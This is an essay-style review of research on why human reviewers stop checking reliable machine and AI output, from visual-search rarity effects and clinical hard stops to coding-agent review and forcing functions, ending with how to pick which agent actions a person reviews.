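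The published figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said the system targeted care that was unnecessary or even harmful, and some of the denials were presumably justified. Cigna had designed the process to work without a check, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why the doctors didn't check.

According to former employees, Cigna's system didn't show doctors the patient's record, so even doctors who noticed a large red instruction to read it before signing would have had nothing to read. Even if the record had been one click away, the doctor with 121,000 denials would have had less than ten seconds to open it, read it and decide. To make real checks possible, Cigna would have had to hire more doctors or send them far fewer claims, for instance by paying the small ones without review, as it had before.

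## How a run of correct results lowers scrutiny

Reviewers may stop checking a machine's output because it keeps being right, even when they have plenty of time and all the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

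### How the expected fault rate falls

A reviewer can reasonably trust a machine more after a run of good work. Suppose the reviewer first guesses that 10% of items are faulty, and holds that guess about as firmly as if they had found one fault in ten items. Their estimate should fall to 5% after ten sound items in a row, and to 1% after 90. In Lijo's search model, reviewers who expect fewer faults spend less time looking, and checking stops being worthwhile when the expected fault rate falls to 0.85%. This reviewer would reach that point after 108 sound items.

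But reviewers can't tell a sound item from one whose fault they missed. Suppose 3% of a machine's items are faulty and the reviewer knows this at first. With Lijo's figures, they check each item for about six minutes and find 72% of the faults. If nobody tells them about the rest, they conclude that only 2.2% of the items were faulty and check the next batch for less than five minutes per item. They then find 61% of the faults and lower their estimate to 1.8%. By the eighth batch they have stopped checking, although six minutes per item would still be worthwhile.

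A less reliable machine doesn't cause this spiral. If 10% of its items are faulty, the reviewer keeps finding enough faults to justify looking, and their estimate settles at about 9%. With these figures, the spiral occurs at fault rates between 0.85% and 3.4%, where the work is worth checking but a reviewer who learns only from the faults they find will eventually give up checking. A reviewer who knew how often they missed faults could adjust their estimate, and a customer complaint would also correct it.

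### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied the effect of such expectations most thoroughly in visual search, where people look for an object that may or may not be in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search artificial images of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with mammograms, skin images and driving hazards.

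People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. People also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Other misses are slips that happen because people get used to answering "absent" and answer too quickly. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their last answer can remove these slips in easy searches but doesn't solve the problem in hard ones.

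Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates how well people can tell targets from other things (sensitivity, or d′) from how much evidence they require before they report one (the criterion, or c). If H is the share of targets that people report and F is the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report one, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

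where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The following invented example compares two baggage screeners with the same sensitivity (d′ = 3). Each screens 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain a threat.

| Criterion | Threats missed | Safe bags flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 7 of 100 | 661 of 9,900 | 668 |
| Strict (c = 1) | 31 of 100 | 61 of 9,900 | 92 |

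A stricter criterion alone can raise misses from 7% to about 30%. It also makes the screener far more accurate overall, because nearly all the bags are safe. The strict screener avoids about 25 needless searches for each additional threat missed. That would be a terrible trade if the threat were a bomb, though a good one if it were only a bottle of water.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional searchers showed much the same shift as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half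 of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

They also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, accurate feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When melanomas were rarer, people who got feedback needed stronger evidence to call an image melanoma, and they missed more of them.

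Reviewers of AI output seldom get feedback on every item, so these experiments may overstate how much the rarity of errors affects them. But a programmer whose test suite passes after nearly every change gets similarly frequent reassurance.

### Slowing, watching and paying searchers

Several measures that ought to make people search harder have failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list experiments that forced people to wait before answering or showed them half of the display at a time. In others, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they searched no more thoroughly. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

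Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, a pair missed about as many targets as its better member would have missed alone. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a later experiment with imitation mammograms in which pairs missed significantly fewer.

Incentives have done better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weakened the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own motivation did too. These results support the view that consequences influence checking, and fit Enke and colleagues' finding that incentives help when a second look can expose the mistake.

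Misleading people about their own record can also help them find more targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told searchers they had missed targets in some images that contained none. The searchers became more willing to report targets and found more of the real ones. In a mammogram task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too willing to report cancer. These false reports act as a warning that targets are more common than they seem, much like the notice about errors that made Kupfer and colleagues' recruiters open more pages. But an employer who used false reports would have to keep deceiving its staff.

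*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* greatly reduced the effect by changing the question. People picked out the item that looked most like a target every time, instead of saying whether a target was present. At an airport, screeners would pick an object out of every bag. Becker and colleagues report that the effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was really a target.

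### Bursts of targets and fake threats

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures in their 2007 experiments. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts in which targets were common helped people find more of the rare targets. People searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a threat, without feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these. In a burst, half the images contained a threat, and people received feedback on every image.

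People then missed rare threats no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so they had become readier to report a threat but no better at recognising one. Chen and Howe describe two later studies, of professionals screening for cervical cancer and of airport screeners, in which bursts also improved sensitivity. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to continue. In the 2007 experiment, they added 40% to the number of images people had to search.

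Chen and Howe looked for a way to add targets without adding work. In the Australian screening programme they studied, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements. They imitated this with students and artificial images, and compared it with a system in which only one student searched each image. In the time this saved, the student searched extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The students knew why the extra images were there.

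In the first experiment, students with the extra images searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. The second experiment used more realistic imitation tumours. Students using the new system found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in sensitivity. Only 13 students served as first readers under both systems in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest gain. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

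Becker and colleagues had more success with a simpler search. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered among the rest. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. These students may have gained more than those who had to judge blurred shapes because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks straight at it.

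In another experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. The extra displays helped them find each letter in proportion to how often those displays contained it. The researchers concluded that the displays worked by changing people's beliefs about how common a particular target was, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

Many countries require airports to do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection. The software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, then reveals that it was fake as soon as the screener spots it. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The system makes threats seem more common and gives screeners a personal reason to look for them, much like the planted faults that Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to find.

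Airports mainly use the system for training and for monitoring performance. Nobody knows how many real threats get past screeners, so it is hard to tell whether fake threats help them find more real ones. Godwin (2009) suggested, based on laboratory experiments, that screeners would perform better if fake threats appeared more often. But Becker and colleagues' results suggest that screeners who mostly see fake guns may get little better at finding an unfamiliar kind of bomb. Fake threats don't seem to need to match real ones exactly, because the guns and knives in Wolfe and colleagues' bursts were different from those in the ordinary images.

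### Seeing the machine fail in training

Seeing a machine fail can teach reviewers to check it. Manzey and colleagues describe two 2008 studies, one of them by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, that used a life-support simulation much like their own. People were more likely to accept the automated aid's diagnosis without fully verifying it if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training.

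Manzey and colleagues tested this further with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then made either five or 20 correct diagnoses before giving the wrong one that served as the test. The table shows how many students followed that wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
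| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail once beforehand cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. Over two hours, students who had seen the failure gradually regained trust in the aid, but they still checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students who had not.

The length of the correct run made no significant difference. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, whereas one would expect more to follow it if each success made students less cautious. The groups were small, and 20 diagnoses in two hours is very little compared with years of work with a reliable machine. But in this experiment, whether students had ever seen the aid fail mattered more than the number of correct diagnoses they had seen.

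Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one of the necessary readings. The other five had looked at them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They had carried out the check as their training required but seem to have stopped paying attention to the result.

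### Rising approval of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether there is a similar decline in scrutiny on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents, mostly during the first half of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

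The shift looks larger when the researchers divide each person's reviews into tenths and compare the first tenth with the last. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues think this is most likely habituation under a growing workload. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). If reviewers had only learned that the agents deserved more trust, the researchers argue, they would have approved more changes but inspected them just as closely. The typical time between an agent proposing a change and the person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which the researchers attribute to a longer queue rather than slower reading.

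The rival explanation is that the code improved and reviewers were right to trust it more. Comments are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who reads every line will still have less to say about better code. Even if reviewers did inspect less, their trust may have been justified, since a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer faults should spend less time looking for them. As with permission prompts, repeated approval may reflect either fatigue or sound judgement.

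Yu and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that better code explains the shift, but none of them rules it out. The code changes did not get smaller, but changes of the same size can contain fewer faults. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But better agents would also raise approval of agents' code without raising approval of human-written code, and all four main agents received updates that year.

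A statistical model linked the rise to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, but the two increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have improved the code they received as they gained experience.

Reviewers approved about seven more changes in every 100 in the late half than in the early half. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this would be rational if the agents had improved, and that they had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers may have let through no more faults than before if the code had improved enough to justify the extra approvals, but as many as seven more flawed changes in every 100 if it had not improved. Planting known faults in both halves would have shown which was closer to the truth.

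### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment that did use seeded faults. Each of 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the supplied tests, and one with a "silent defect", a fault that the tests did not catch. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

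In one task, for example, the agent had to add up the charges on gym members' accounts, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this error, but someone could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should then be zero.

People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. The table shows where each attempt ended.

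| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, people had done something beyond the required tests, so very few failed because they had not thought to check. Most failed because their checks could not have revealed the fault. One participant asked the agent to handle unusual cases itself, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and many of them also relied on passing tests.

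More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success rates also varied by defect, from 75% for the missing refunds to 8% for code that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

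Skill is probably only part of the explanation, because a general check is also quicker than a targeted one. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve as much effort.

People's confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Asking reviewers whether they were sure would therefore have exposed few of the faults they missed.

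Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked slightly better. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

The time people took differed much more, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Anyone who finds a defect also has to spend time fixing it, so this doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped the people who missed one. People who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which may mean they were reading or thinking. Software that measures activity by keystrokes could wrongly classify this time as inattention.

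The researchers also tested whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly revived people's scrutiny and that a single success was enough to undo it.

The evidence for this is thin, because only six people had a correct task in between. People also caught about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after. If the failure's effect had worn off, those six people should have done about as well as people who had not yet seen a failure, but they did much worse. Chance or harder tasks may therefore explain part of the gap, although it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty.

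The result also contrasts with Manzey and colleagues' experiment, where students kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses after one failure. This may be because the life-support aid gave no sign that its diagnosis was wrong, so students learned that they had to verify it themselves. The coding agent's visible failures came with a failed test and a comment explaining the problem, which may have led people to expect the tests to catch its mistakes.

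People fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to check beyond the supplied tests (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second), but the share who produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share who recognised it rose from 31% to 54%. One participant had felt sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

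Learning about an escaped fault may thus have given reviewers the correction they usually lack. Their average confidence rating on silent-defect tasks barely changed, though, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone had completed three similar tasks by then. A control group that did both rounds without seeing any results would have shown how much of the gain came from the feedback.

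## Making checks easier or compulsory

In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, most people who missed a silent defect had tried to check, but their checks could not have revealed it. An organisation can respond by giving reviewers a quicker way to test the machine's answer, making them think before they see that answer, or blocking the work until they meet some condition.

### A route drawn on the maze

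*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested whether people check more when checking is quicker. Online workers saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some workers also saw an explanation, a highlighted line showing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would discover the mistake.

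In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no detectable difference in small mazes (10 squares wide) or medium ones (25 squares). In large mazes (50 squares), people who saw it followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and got more mazes right. Another 170 people received the same route written as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation.

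Some invented numbers show why this pattern makes sense. Suppose a wrong answer makes someone lose five minutes. A small maze takes ten seconds to solve and a large one takes two minutes. Following a highlighted route takes 20 seconds and following written directions takes a minute. Anyone who finds that the route is wrong then has to solve the maze. The table gives the average total time for each choice.

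| Maze | Accept the AI's answer | Check the AI's route | Solve the maze alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 seconds | – | 10 seconds |
| Large, no route | 60 seconds | – | 120 seconds |
| Large, written directions | 60 seconds | 84 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Large, highlighted route | 60 seconds | 44 seconds | 120 seconds |

People would solve the small mazes themselves and would check the AI's route in a large maze only if the route was highlighted. But even a quick check can stop being worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people would lose 15 seconds on average by accepting its answer and 26 by checking a highlighted route.

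Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, paying 114 people 1 cent for each correct answer on large mazes in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more. This fits the idea that money helps when effort can expose the mistake, since anyone who keeps trying can solve a maze. The highlighted route seems to have helped more than the fiftyfold increase in pay (estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93), but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models.

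In a final experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit payment to get an explanation with their next maze. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They apparently recognised which explanations would save them effort.

When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. The blue line attracted attention, but it also showed people exactly where the fault was, so this result doesn't show that salience alone is enough. Software that can recognise its own mistakes so reliably could correct them. The ordinary highlighted routes were also unusually helpful, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route, whereas a real AI system can give a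 convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

### Explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI system's explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the system's answer. They collected 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and an explanation. They counted a result as a success if the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

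| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Person and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people using the AI also did better than people alone or the AI alone when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

Most of the unsuccessful explanations described how the AI had reached its answer. For example, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime might show that it gave most weight to the defendant's age and previous arrests. A judge can decide whether this seems reasonable but still can't tell whether the prediction is right. By contrast, if an AI answers a trivia question and quotes a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can see at once whether the sentence supports the answer.

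Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to solutions of the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed one only requires looking at each connection once. A proposed route through a maze can be checked in a similar way. If the route crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning is wrong, but the check doesn't show which exit is right.

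The close match between verification and success may partly reflect how Fok and Weld classified the explanations. They did so after the experiments had been published, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so some cases could have gone either way. Their argument also implies that better explanations can do little for many tasks. For example, nobody can verify a prediction about a defendant's future from the case file.

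Some designers leave out part of an explanation, hoping that people will think harder if they have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which left people less to work out themselves, reduced it more.

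### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer to make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

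With one forcing function, people answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. With another, they waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image. With the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Some of the other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and the rest had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people. The three forcing functions did about equally well, so the table combines them.

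| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing functions clearly reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. This implies that people did worse when the AI was right, picking the correct ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The forcing functions seem to have made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

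People found the forcing functions more complex, but their trust in the AI and willingness to use the system fell only slightly. These drops were not statistically significant across the whole group, but they were significant among people with a high "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying demanding mental work.

People who enjoy thinking hard, described as having a high need for cognition, seemed to benefit most from forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues warn that these could therefore widen the gap between them and other people. The evidence depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But the share who picked the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second, a small difference.

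More recent results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved predictions of diabetes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which questions about an AI system's answer helped people recognise flawed claims. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people with a low need for cognition.

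Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on a task closer to office work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the five contained a planted fault, such as a missing or unsuitable step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

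According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. That group accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group with "what if" questions. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the three groups differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions roughly halved the odds of judging a draft correctly. The two analyses suggest opposite effects, so the experiment gives little reason to add such questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

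Forcing functions may depend, as bonuses do, on further thought being able to expose the mistake. People who looked at the meals without AI found the right ingredient about half the time, so many had something to gain from thinking for themselves. But someone predicting a psychiatric patient's behaviour may think for much longer and get no closer to the answer.

### Blocking a dangerous prescription

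A hard stop prevents the user from continuing until they meet a condition. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* contrasts it with a soft stop, which usually requires the user only to acknowledge an alert. Some hard stops can't be overridden, while others let the user continue after taking a substantial step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

In 2006, Brian Strom and his colleagues began a trial of a "nearly hard stop" at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. It was meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The software blocked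 the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard stop or to the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual procedure. The ten-minute limit may have favoured the nearly hard stop, because a pharmacist could have persuaded a clinician to change the prescription after that.

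The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group, two who needed the antibiotic immediately and two who needed warfarin, had their treatment delayed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine said the delays harmed none of the patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the system "actually hurt people".

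The nearly hard stop may have been worthwhile despite the four delays. If clinicians who faced it had responded as the others did, they would have withheld the order after only about 26 of the 194 alerts. The stop therefore prevented about 85 more orders, or 21 for each delay. If more than one in 21 of those orders would have caused serious bleeding, the stop prevented more bleeds than it caused delays. The trial was too small and too short to measure how many would have.

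The ethics board had originally rejected the study because it thought the hard stop would obviously work, so giving the other group the usual procedure would be unethical.

As with the prompts that asked doctors to justify antibiotics, the success rate can't show how many clinicians reconsidered the treatment and how many only wanted to avoid the extra step. The delays suggest that the stop sometimes prevented orders that would have passed a proper check.

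### Complying without checking

Many systems require clinicians to respond to an alert but don't block the order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared this kind of alert with an ordinary passive one for patients on warfarin who were about to receive a common type of painkiller. Requiring a response did not make clinicians any less likely to prescribe the two drugs together.

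People can satisfy a requirement to check without checking anything. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors could type a reason for dismissing an alert. Of the 13,461 typed reasons, 68% were meaningless characters such as "S" or "CCCC". Doctors could also choose a reason from a menu, and their most common choice was "physician approved override", which means only that the doctor had overridden the alert.

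Software could reject "CCCC" as a reason, but a doctor could then paste the same plausible sentence into every box. The records would look better, but empty reasons would be harder to spot.

*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes an alert that some prescribers saw after the state limited opioid prescriptions by law. The alert asked whether they were complying with the law, and they could answer "yes" or "no". A prescriber can tick "yes" without comparing the dose with the limit, so the answer creates a record of compliance even if nobody has checked.

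Other responses only promise later action. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. To override it, clinicians had to choose a reason from a list that included "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient". They overrode or deferred more than half of the alerts, and signed only about a third of the recommended orders they accepted. A hospital that counted clicks on "accept" would have greatly overestimated how often the alert changed treatment.

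A required response is harder to fake when people can produce it only by checking. Typing the publisher's name worked in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments because the name contained the evidence of the fault. Similarly, reviewers asked to copy a figure from the original source have to find it, but they could confirm that they had read the source without opening it. The requirement has to apply to approvals as well as rejections. Beck and colleagues asked for a figure only when workers disagreed with the AI, which gave the workers a reason to agree.

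Even genuine checks can become a burden if people must check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded students' work. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI handled badly.

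The following table compares the measures.

| Measure | Main cost | What it changed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicker verification | Designing a check for each task | Less overreliance and better accuracy in large mazes | People ignore the explanation or believe a false one |
| Thinking first | Reviewers' time, including on sound work | Less overreliance on meals, but no gain in overall accuracy | People enter any answer, or wait without thinking |
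| Required response | A few seconds for each alert | Little or nothing in the warfarin and painkiller trial | People type nonsense, paste a stock reason or tick "yes" |
| Hard stop | Delays when the rule is wrong | Far fewer orders for the blocked drugs | People certify falsely, or give up an order that the patient needs |

Of these measures, only quicker verification reduces the reviewer's work. The others add to it, so reviewers have a reason to look for a way around them, as Holstein and colleagues' participants did with the flat bonus.

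### The patient-safety ranking

Patient-safety specialists often rank measures by how little they rely on people's memory and attention. In 1999 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit organisation, published a well-known ranking for preventing medication errors. Forcing functions are at the top, followed by automation, standard procedures, checklists and double checks, and rules, with training and appeals to be careful at the bottom. A forcing function in this sense makes a mistake physically difficult or impossible. For example, a car can't leave "park" until the driver presses the brake. Buçinca and colleagues' designs are much weaker, because people can still accept a wrong answer.

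The ranking is based on sound reasoning, since a tired nurse can forget her training but can't connect a tube that doesn't fit. Much of the evidence in earlier sections also supports ranking reminders and training low. But few studies compare measures from different levels on the same problem, and the available results don't always follow the ranking.

The strongest support comes from measures that remove a choice. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* reviewed studies in which hospitals deleted a test from the ordering system or from clinicians' lists of common orders. Tests and spending fell in every study, but there were only three, and a fall in testing is good only if patients didn't need the tests.

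Less drastic changes do not show the advantage over alerts that their higher ranking implies. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts (43%). Changes to order sets and preference lists, which make some choices easier to select than others, had favourable results in 5 of 13 studies (38%). However, the studies covered different kinds of care, and the counts don't reflect how large each effect was.

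The antibiotic trial described earlier is a clearer exception. Monthly emails comparing doctors with their colleagues had a longer-lasting effect than prompts that required a written reason, even though the emails would rank near the bottom because they neither prevent nor delay a prescription.

The ranking also doesn't account for whether the rule a forcing function enforces is right. A hard stop blocks an action even when it is appropriate, so it suits problems where exceptions are very rare. Penn Medicine says that about 300 of its patients a year receive both warfarin and the antibiotic, sometimes for good reason, and that it went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor.

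Hard stops may also work best when people seldom meet them. In a review of hard stops reported by TechTarget, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of them to how rarely they appeared. The reviewers advised hospitals to involve users in the design and to look carefully for harm. If the invented alert rule from the section on clinicians were a hard stop, it would block 22 safe prescriptions for every dangerous one.

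## Designing human review of advanced AI

A hospital can block prescriptions for two drugs that should rarely be taken together, but no such rule covers most of what an AI agent does. People have to judge some of those actions, and they can properly check only as many as they have time for.

In this example with invented numbers, one reviewer has 360 minutes a day, and the agents take 2,000 actions a day, 20 of them faulty. Finding a fault takes five minutes on average, as in Lijo's search model. Reviewing every action leaves 10.8 seconds for each, while reviewing 30 leaves 12 minutes.

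### Choosing what a person reviews

At 10.8 seconds per action, the reviewer has a 3.5% chance of catching each fault and finds, on average, fewer than one of the 20 a day. Spending twelve minutes on each action raises the chance to 91%, but 30 actions drawn at random would contain a fault on only about one day in four, so the reviewer would find even fewer faults than by glancing at every action. Longer checks find more faults only if the organisation can tell which actions are risky. In this example, the chosen actions have to be at least 2.6 times as likely to be faulty as the average one. The real threshold is probably lower, because 10.8 seconds may not be enough to open the evidence.

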